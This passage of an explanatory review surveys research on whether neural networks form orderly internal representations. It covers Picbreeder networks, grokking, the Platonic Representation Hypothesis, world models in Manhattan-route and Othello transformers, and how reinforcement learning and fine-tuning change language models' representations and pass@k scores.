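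Kumar and colleagues' evidence consists of three pictures, and they judge order mostly by eye. The three networks may not be unusual, since Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune studied Picbreeder networks systematically in 2018 and found that orderly ones were common, according to Kumar and colleagues. Still, a numerical measure, such as how closely each hidden pattern matches its mirror image, would make the comparison much stronger. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, cite an undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu that applies total variation to hidden patterns. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for busy patterns and low for smooth ones. But a smooth pattern can still be lopsided, so total variation would measure only part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by order.

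### Rewarding patterns that compress

Sheppard and colleagues tried to make gradient descent itself produce orderly networks. They added an autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct its input after squeezing it through a very narrow layer. They call this autoencoder a unified factored organiser, or UFO.

In one version, the autoencoder receives the picture made by a single hidden neuron, which consists of 65,536 values, and has to reconstruct it from two numbers and a label for the type of neuron. This can work well only if the hidden patterns are simple or have a lot in common. The main network then learns to minimise

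L = L_task + λL_aux,

where L_task is the error in its picture, L_aux is the autoencoder's average squared reconstruction error, and λ sets how much the second error counts. The training program raises λ gradually from zero, so the main network can begin to learn the picture first.

The main network could lower L_aux without becoming tidier by shrinking all its hidden values towards zero. To prevent this, Sheppard and colleagues rescale each neuron's values to the same average and spread before passing them to the autoencoder. The autoencoder could also lower L_aux by getting better at reconstructing untidy patterns. The researchers therefore train it only on the parts it already reconstructs best, and the main network has to change the rest.

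A second version compresses the values of all the neurons in a layer at a single pixel. This version is more practical for large problems because the size of the autoencoder's input no longer grows with the number of possible inputs to the main network.

Sheppard and colleagues used both versions to train networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. The best networks had noticeably more symmetric hidden patterns than an ordinary trained network. But some random starting weights gave worse patterns, and unsuitable settings produced a poor butterfly. Even the successful networks scored slightly lower because they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

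The network trained with the first version also had many hidden patterns that were nearly the same. Kumar and colleagues include redundancy in their definition of a fractured representation, so this network's representation was not fully unified, even though its patterns were symmetric. Weight sweeps would have tested whether one feature could change without disturbing the others, but Sheppard and colleagues did not report any for these networks.

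### Grokking

A tidy hidden pattern has little value unless it helps the network do something. Sheppard and colleagues looked for such a benefit in grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen cases jumps long after it has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small networks learning arithmetic.

The task was division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. Dividing x by y means finding the number z for which y × z leaves a remainder of x when divided by 97. For example, 5/3 = 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 97 + 5. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half. They said a network had grokked once it answered at least 99% of the unseen problems correctly.

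Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and is a well-known way to speed up grokking. In a typical run with weight decay alone, the network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but almost none of the unseen ones right for tens of thousands more. It grokked after about 79,000 steps.

The network changed gradually inside, even though its accuracy seemed to jump suddenly. Sheppard and colleagues redrew each hidden neuron as a picture with the two numbers in the problem, x and y, as the axes. Faint regular patterns appeared well before the network grokked and slowly became clearer. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues had found a similar gradual change in a network learning modular addition.

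If the autoencoder encourages such patterns, grokking should happen sooner with it. Sheppard and colleagues tested this with eight random seeds for each version. They applied the autoencoder either to hidden neurons or to attention weights, the numbers that set how much a transformer draws on each part of its input. As controls, they used an autoencoder that learned from all the patterns and one that kept its random starting weights. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to grok. The table shows the median with each kind of autoencoder added.

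| What the autoencoder compresses | Learns from the best-reconstructed parts | Learns from everything | Never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs grokked |
| A layer's neurons, on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights, on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

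The fastest version grokked in 8,000 steps, about 12 times sooner than with weight decay alone, and all eight of its runs succeeded. Selective learning beat both controls in every row. But an autoencoder with fixed random weights also cut the number of steps by more than half when it compressed whole layers, so some of the benefit comes from forcing a layer's values through a narrow bottleneck, even if the autoencoder hasn't learned what orderly patterns look like.

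These speed-ups are measured in training steps, which leaves out the extra computation the autoencoder requires. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the autoencoder's settings by trial and error but kept weight decay at one value. They chose that value partly because it made the ordinary network grok reliably at around 100,000 steps, so the gap might have been narrower with a baseline that grokked sooner. They cite independent work by Maksim Kazanskii, who sped up grokking in transformers about twofold by pushing each layer's values towards fewer dimensions. His result supports the general idea, though the effect was much smaller and the settings were different.

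The autoencoder mainly changed how soon the networks generalised, since those trained by ordinary gradient descent also reached 99%. All eight networks with weight decay alone eventually grokked. So did all eight with neither weight decay nor an autoencoder, although their median run took 1.255 million steps. Without weight decay, the fastest autoencoder cut the median to 11,000 steps, but two of its eight runs failed to grok within 4 million.

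Gradient descent towards a fixed target therefore doesn't have to produce disorder. In the run with weight decay alone, regular patterns formed without an autoencoder, breeders or a growing network, and accuracy on unseen problems improved as they formed. This fits the view that a better score can accompany a better representation, if the score is measured on new cases. Accuracy on the training problems was no guide to the quality of the representation, because it was already close to 100% while the network was still disorganised.

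The result doesn't contradict what Kumar and colleagues found in their pictures. They attributed their finding to "conventional" training towards a single fixed target, and allowed that a suitable extra penalty might help. Their skull network was penalised only for wrong pixels, and it could remove that error with a patchwork representation. It would be useful to know whether weight decay and a much longer run would make that representation more orderly too.

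Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both papers, and Stanley also helped to create Picbreeder, so Sheppard and colleagues are not independent judges of the hypothesis. Even so, the first paper suggested that order might require an open-ended search, while the second obtained some order by adding a term to the loss.

### Signs of disorder in language models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence that large language models are also fractured comes mostly from odd mistakes. They told GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, that someone had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things the person had. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They concluded that it used different methods to add different kinds of object.

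They found similar mismatches in GPT-4o in 2025. The model could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. It could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

A fractured mechanism would explain these mistakes, but so would other things. When GPT-4o replaced the first word of "I am coming for tomorrow that way", it also changed "am" to "are" or "were", which it had been told to leave alone. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign that grammar and instruction-following are entangled. But the instruction conflicts with grammar in this sentence, which doesn't happen in a list of numbers. The model may have separate mechanisms for the two and have given grammar too much weight. Each task was also tried only three times.

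Correct answers are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's counting mistake, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may have developed a unified way of counting, or may have learned enough separate methods to cover the usual cases, as the trained skull network did. Behaviour on familiar tasks cannot settle whether a model's representations are fractured if only its mistakes count as evidence. Researchers have to look inside the models or test them on cases their training is unlikely to have covered.

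Studies of networks' internals have given mixed results. Some found that networks trained on arithmetic or moves in the board game Othello relied on collections of narrow rules. But Sheppard and colleagues also cite studies that found smooth, regular structures in language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. They mention a recent essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, *Neural networks are already clean*, which suggests that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

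Sheppard and colleagues suggest that both kinds of finding could be right, because a model may develop orderly representations of subjects that are common in its training data and fractured representations of rare ones. Grokking gives some reason to expect this, since Power and colleagues found that it takes exponentially more training steps as the training set shrinks. But subjects in a language model overlap much more than modular division problems do, and what the model learns about a common subject may help it organise a rare one.

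## Do better-performing models converge on better representations?

The trained skull network drew the right picture, but its internal representation was disorderly. Capable networks trained separately often organise their inputs alike, which we would not expect if such disorder were typical. Huh and colleagues explain this similarity with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. They treat photographs and sentences as shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should come to represent that world in the same way.

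### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For every input i, they list its k nearest neighbours in one network, Aᵢ, and in the other, Bᵢ. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

(1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k.

Suppose k is 3 and the input is a photograph of a beagle. Its nearest neighbours in the image network are photographs of a wolf, a fox and a cat. A language model processes only the captions, and in that model the beagle caption's nearest neighbours are the captions for the wolf, the cat and a kennel. The two lists share two of their three entries, so the beagle scores 2/3. If two other photographs score 1/3 and 0, the average score for the three photographs is 1/3.

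Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set k to 10. They compared three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with several kinds of image network and kept the score from the best-matching layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image networks. Language models that shared more neighbours with DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

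The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with much left to explain.

Their comparison of 78 vision models has a different weakness. Most were small ResNets, which between them were trained on dozens of image collections, some of them synthetic. The weak models' representations may therefore have differed partly because the models were trained on different images.

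### Why networks might agree

Huh and colleagues propose two causes of convergence besides the constraints that each extra task imposes. The first is that large networks are more likely to reach the best representation, whereas small ones may be unable to compute it and so learn different substitutes. The second is a bias towards simplicity. Large networks can fit the same data in more ways, which could make their representations differ, but training tends to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size.

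They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. With enough data, such a network gives observations a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

apart from a constant. If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes, and appear together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the similarity is about 1.6. A network that learned from captions would arrive at the same number, provided that every event corresponded to exactly one picture and one caption. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed ones improved the alignment.

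They expect convergence only among models that must do many tasks well. A system optimised for one narrow purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Tuning a model to a single benchmark is similar, and the representations in CLIP networks did become less like those in language models after further training on ImageNet.

Some of the evidence that general models converge comes from outside vision and language. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models of molecules, materials and proteins represent matter more similarly as their performance improves.

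### A larger collection and a fairer zero

In a small collection, the image network and the language model might both choose a wolf as the nearest neighbour of a beagle asleep on a sofa, because nothing in it is closer. If a cat asleep on a sofa and a beagle running on a beach are added, the image network may choose the cat and the language model may choose the other beagle. Both choices are reasonable, but if k is 1, the first beagle's score falls from 1 to 0.

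*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) tested this with up to 15 million pictures. The agreement score between DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A larger collection makes the test stricter for any pair of models, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten pictures, the agreement between image and language models held steady too. Image and language models seem to agree on broad categories but to arrange the details within them differently.

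The link with performance also weakened. With a million pictures and k fixed at 10, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2. When Koepke and colleagues tested newer language models on the original 1,024 pictures, the upward trend stopped for models ranked by reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued for models ranked by text prediction and common sense.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the measures used to compare models can make larger ones look more alike even when they are not. Centred kernel alignment, the measure of overall arrangement that Kornblith and colleagues used, gives even unrelated networks a positive score, and the score rises with the number of neurons per layer. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so searching for the best match gives a higher score by chance.

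To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, repeated the whole search each time, and found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled the real score, s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 into about 0.14. Across 204 pairs of models, it lowered the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

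That conclusion is not settled. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that, with Huh and colleagues' data preparation, the corrected measure of overall arrangement still rose with language model size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two measures also differ in what they compare, since one counts shared relations and the other depends on distances.

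Koepke and colleagues suggest how their results could fit with the neighbour score that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about the nearest 1%, so the score reflects the same coarse agreement that remained in the larger collections.

### Agreeing on a mistake

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that their representations are correct. Landau and Keren argue that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. For example, the similarity formula above places ImageNet's tench, a fish, close to the hands that hold it, and every network that learns the dataset's statistics well will do the same.

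*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to the endpoint Huh and colleagues propose, because it is a probability distribution over events, not a representation. The similarity formula is a clearer candidate for the endpoint, but it describes only which things occur together, not why.

Language models share mistakes, and better ones share more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*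 (2026), three language models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Some shared errors are reasonable. One wrong answer may be nearly right, and an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But models that learn from much the same text can also pick up the same false belief, and getting better at predicting that text would strengthen the belief.

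### Routes through Manhattan

A more direct test requires a world whose true structure researchers know. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses Manhattan's street network, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The researchers trained transformers on lists of turns, each beginning with an origin and a destination. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered, and a third from random walks.

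All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. Vafa and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the taxi's current intersection from each network's internal values. It was correct more than 90% of the time for all three networks.

However, choosing a legal move can be easy. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, where players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

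They therefore tested whether each network treated two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, as equivalent. Any continuation that is legal after one route is also legal after the other, and a network that always treated them this way would have a compression score of 1. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. The last four columns show the percentage of trips that stayed legal at different probabilities of a detour at each turn.

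| Training routes | Compression | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Routes from the true map, with errors added at the same rate, produced a much more accurate map, so occasional errors did not explain these defects.

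In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the random-walk network. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's internal values with at least 90% accuracy. To check whether the network used this information, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for another one near the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the right move for the new position in more than half of the trials.

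Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to crowding. The network's patterns for more than 4,500 intersections mostly vary along only 244 dimensions, so they overlap, and the network can confuse one place with another. This happened most often on long trips when the destination was still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. When they kept reinforcing the correct position, success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The internal map was therefore mostly accurate, and much better than the strange drawing made it look, but the network often lost its place on it.

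This defence doesn't extend to the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on altered routes. The earlier probe did well on these networks because it measured average accuracy over positions in trips, whereas Beckmann and colleagues tested each intersection separately and counted only those identified with high accuracy. These two networks' next turns were nearly perfect even though their maps were poor.

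### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics. They simulated planets orbiting stars according to Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen.

They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of that force as

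F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance should therefore cut the force to a quarter. The network predicted the forces poorly, and when Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that described its predictions, they found a nonsensical one. The formula also changed with the part of the data they used.

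Predicting an orbit doesn't require a force law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and the network may have learned similar geometric patterns. Fine-tuning on a few examples tests what a network learns easily, so it could miss information that the network holds in a form that is hard to use. But anyone reusing the network for a new physics problem needs that information in a usable form. Vafa and colleagues found that models that adapted more in line with the true structure also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on that structure.

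### What an Othello network knows

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It chooses legal moves more than 99% of the time, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Li and colleagues read the board position from the network's internal values. When they altered those values to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit it.

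*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than the disc's colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports this. A probe can predict much of the board from where players have placed their discs, without tracking any flips, so the paper measured the accuracy of this shortcut and compared other probes with it. A linear probe for black and white discs was 74.5% accurate, no better than the shortcut. A linear probe for the player's own and opposing discs was 98.6% accurate and achieved 92% of the possible gain from knowing the flips.

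Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, and they learned very similar features. This supports the optimistic view better than agreement about photographs does, because in Othello the shared features can be checked against the correct board.

Other tests were less favourable. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues compared a network trained on synthetic games with one trained on championship games. Both did well on legal moves and on the probe. But the championship network usually failed to treat different openings as equivalent when they led to the same board, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves. The synthetic-game network played almost perfectly under the same conditions.

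In 2025, Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few examples, and examined how they labelled other boards. The networks tended to group different boards together if they had the same legal next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, which also had an accurate map. The grouping even helped, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns can still make a legal turn. So a network that groups boards by legal moves may still represent the board itself.

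The network could also compute an accurate board using many narrow rules, without any general method for flipping discs. One rule might mark a disc as flipped after a particular capture along a row, and another might cover a similar capture along a diagonal. The studies of narrow rules that Sheppard and colleagues cite suggest this, and *Emergent Linear Representations* reports hints that the network uses several separate mechanisms to find legal moves near the end of a game. A probe that reads the board correctly cannot distinguish a collection of narrow rules from a single general method, so the network's representation could be correct but fractured.

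### Incomplete maps and damaged maps

The taxi networks trained on shortest routes scored well despite having poor maps, but this doesn't show that raising their scores made the maps worse, because neither taxi study reports an earlier version of those networks with a better map. The training routes are a more likely cause. The network trained on altered routes saw about ten times as many trips as the one trained on shortest routes, but its compression score was no better, so the variety of routes probably matters more than the number of trips.

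Beckmann and colleagues followed one smaller random-walk network through training and found that optimising next-turn prediction improved its internal map. The network learned which turns were legal and which direction led to the destination before it could track its location precisely. Its performance on detours improved as its location tracking became more precise.

On a simple logic task, more accurate language models also showed no sign of worse representations. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models, now several generations old, puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21, so it often treated equivalent sets of clues differently. Across the eight models, however, the correlation between puzzle accuracy and compression was about +0.5. Eight models are too few to establish that compression improves with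 accuracy, but a harmful effect of accuracy would have pushed the correlation in the negative direction.

Changing the training target can improve a network's incomplete map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size trained on random walks. A probe recovered 94.8% of street connections from the network trained this way and 81.9% from the one trained only on turns. The two produced legal routes at almost the same rate, 97.3% and 96.7%, so developers looking only at that score would have had little reason to prefer the network with the better map.

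## Does tuning language models for benchmarks damage what they had learned?

The taxi and Othello networks each learned one task from one kind of data. Developers build a large language model in stages, and they do much of their tuning for benchmarks after it has learned a great deal from ordinary text. Researchers can therefore compare how the same model behaves, or how it represents its inputs, before and after this tuning. The two kinds of evidence need separate treatment because a model can behave worse without having lost any information, and its hidden values can change without harm.

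Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the base model further to reproduce example answers written by people or a stronger model.

Many developers then use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and a checking program finds that three have the right final number. Each of those three gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without showing the model a worked solution. This method directly optimises a score, because the average reward equals the model's first-try accuracy on the training problems.

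### Mathematics training and other tasks

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two versions had supervised training on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers. One of these versions learned from solutions with long reasoning, and the other from solutions written with the larger model's reasoning mode switched off. The third version was trained by reinforcement learning and received only the correct final answers.

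They then gave each version four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning) and four that need little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions). The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
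| Supervised, reasoning off | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Two of the averages for other reasoning differ from the printed ones (45.2 and 60.0), which do not match the individual scores.

Reinforcement learning improved all three averages. Supervised training improved the first two, but the long-reasoning version lost more than half its accuracy on the remaining tests. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 published models, although those models also differed in size, data and design.

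The supervised versions' scores may have dropped without the models having forgotten anything. On HaluEval, where a model must say whether a text contains invented facts, the long-reasoning version scored 2.3%, against 35.7% for the base model. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50%, so the model may often have failed to answer in the form that the scoring program required. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, a supervised model used the deliberation it had learned, though the task didn't need it, and scattered words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" through its response.

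The choice of training method does not fully explain the losses either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on Huan and colleagues' data. Reinforcement learning raised both models' mathematics scores, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Supervised training made Gemma worse on every task outside mathematics, whereas Qwen improved on some. Cheng and colleagues point out that a larger Qwen model had written the example solutions. Imitating them probably required a smaller change in Qwen than in Gemma.

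### What moved inside

Huan and colleagues also examined the hidden values in each layer. They reduced these values to the two directions of greatest variation and measured how far the average position of a set of inputs had moved from its position in the base model. The units have no everyday meaning, but the distances can be compared with each other.

| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
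|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Supervised, reasoning off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

Reinforcement learning changed the average least in every column. Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the model's general structure, and that supervised training causes drift that explains the forgetting.

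The last column is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because the size of the shift evidently does not predict the loss. The long-reasoning and reinforcement-learning versions moved nearly the same distance (38.2 and 36.9), but their accuracies on those tests were 21.1% and 53.2%. The version trained with reasoning off moved three times as far as the long-reasoning version, yet scored higher.

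One reason may be that the average of the hidden values can shift without the model losing information. If training added the same amount to the hidden values for every input, the differences between inputs would stay the same. Comparing which inputs have similar hidden values before and after training avoids this problem. *RL's Razor* (2025) did this with random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the tuning task. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

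However, reinforcement learning sometimes does change representations. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning that trained it to use external tools. Centred kernel alignment between the two versions dropped sharply in the early layers, by about as much for ordinary mathematics questions as for questions about tools.

These studies measure change in representations, and a changed representation may be better, worse or equally good. Supervised models drifted more and scored lower, which makes damage plausible. To confirm damage, researchers would need to show that the drift removed something the model needed, for example by restoring the old hidden values and checking whether the old accuracy returned.

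### Thirteen checkpoints of one small model

A before-and-after comparison can also miss changes that happen during training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved during a single reinforcement learning run. The model's first-try accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, rose from 0.580 to 0.613.

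They took problems the model had solved correctly and introduced a mistake in an early step of each solution, for example by adding 3 to a number, swapping one arithmetic operation for another, or changing the scale of a result. They then trained linear probes to distinguish the corrupted solutions from the clean ones using the model's hidden values.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen corrupted example as more likely to be corrupted than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For the mistake of adding 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints. That 0.042 range is about as large as the uncertainty in a single measurement, and the results for the other two mistakes varied just as little. Bangera and Gupta also checked 17 layers at five checkpoints, and only one layer varied more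 than they would expect from noise.

A flat result could mean that the method cannot detect changes. To check this, they trained the same kind of probe to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the reasoning steps, so training had changed the hidden values mainly where the model gives its answer.

This is evidence against damage, since accuracy rose while the signal for arithmetic mistakes stayed as readable as before. It is also evidence against the expectation that a better score brings a better representation. But the result covers one small model, one subject and an improvement of only 3.3 percentage points. The first checkpoint comes from step 200, so any earlier change would be invisible. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model might have started using it differently. The title's claim about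 the "mind" goes well beyond this single signal.

### Longer pretraining and more fragile parameters

Developers also raise scores by pretraining for longer. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that this can make a model harder to fine-tune. They took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions.

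Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining did better on every task the team tested. After fine-tuning, the order partly reversed. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, the last 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining brought no benefit after fine-tuning.

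Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and propose that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. They could not test this cleanly on the saved versions of OLMo-1B, because the learning rate had also been falling during pretraining. So they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and let the learning rate fall to zero in each. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters and measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

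The same amount of noise did more harm to models with more pretraining. Made-up numbers show how this can reverse the ranking:

| Pretraining | Perplexity before noise | Increase from noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Medium | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Long | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The model improves with each stage of pretraining if its parameters are then left unchanged. When noise is added to the parameters, a medium amount of pretraining gives the best result, because the last stage adds only 1 point to the score but increases the loss from noise by 3 points. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also made the model worse after too much pretraining, and with larger learning rates the decline began earlier. Smaller changes to the parameters do less harm, but they also limit how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

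Of all the results on language models here, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that improving a score makes something else worse. The base model's score rose while an unscored property, the parameters' tolerance of change, declined. Experiments with small models isolated the length of pretraining as the cause. However, the team did not show that the hidden representations had become less accurate or less orderly. They also saw no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, at least up to 3 trillion tokens, so larger models may reach the turning point much later.

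### Better first answers, fewer solvable problems

First-try accuracy says little about how many different problems a model could solve if it had several attempts. Researchers measure this breadth with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem at each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 11%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never, which raises pass@1 to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, so its pass@256 is about 99.7%, while the trained model's is 50%. The base model scores higher whenever both models get nine or more attempts.

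Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning improved models' first attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, but that the base models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

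They also followed a single model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell steadily. Increasing the randomness of the trained model's answers did not restore the range of problems it could solve.

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that reinforcement learning teaches no new ways of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model could not also solve. For two of the problems, they calculated that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. This supervised training widened the range of problems the model could solve, although supervised training did much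 harm in Huan and colleagues' broader tests.

### Guesses, timing and choice of problems

The most obvious objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can be right by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find about 64% of the answers within 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this criticism of mathematics tests in general. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Counting only attempts with sound reasoning made the comparison more favourable to reinforcement learning, most clearly on AIME 2025.

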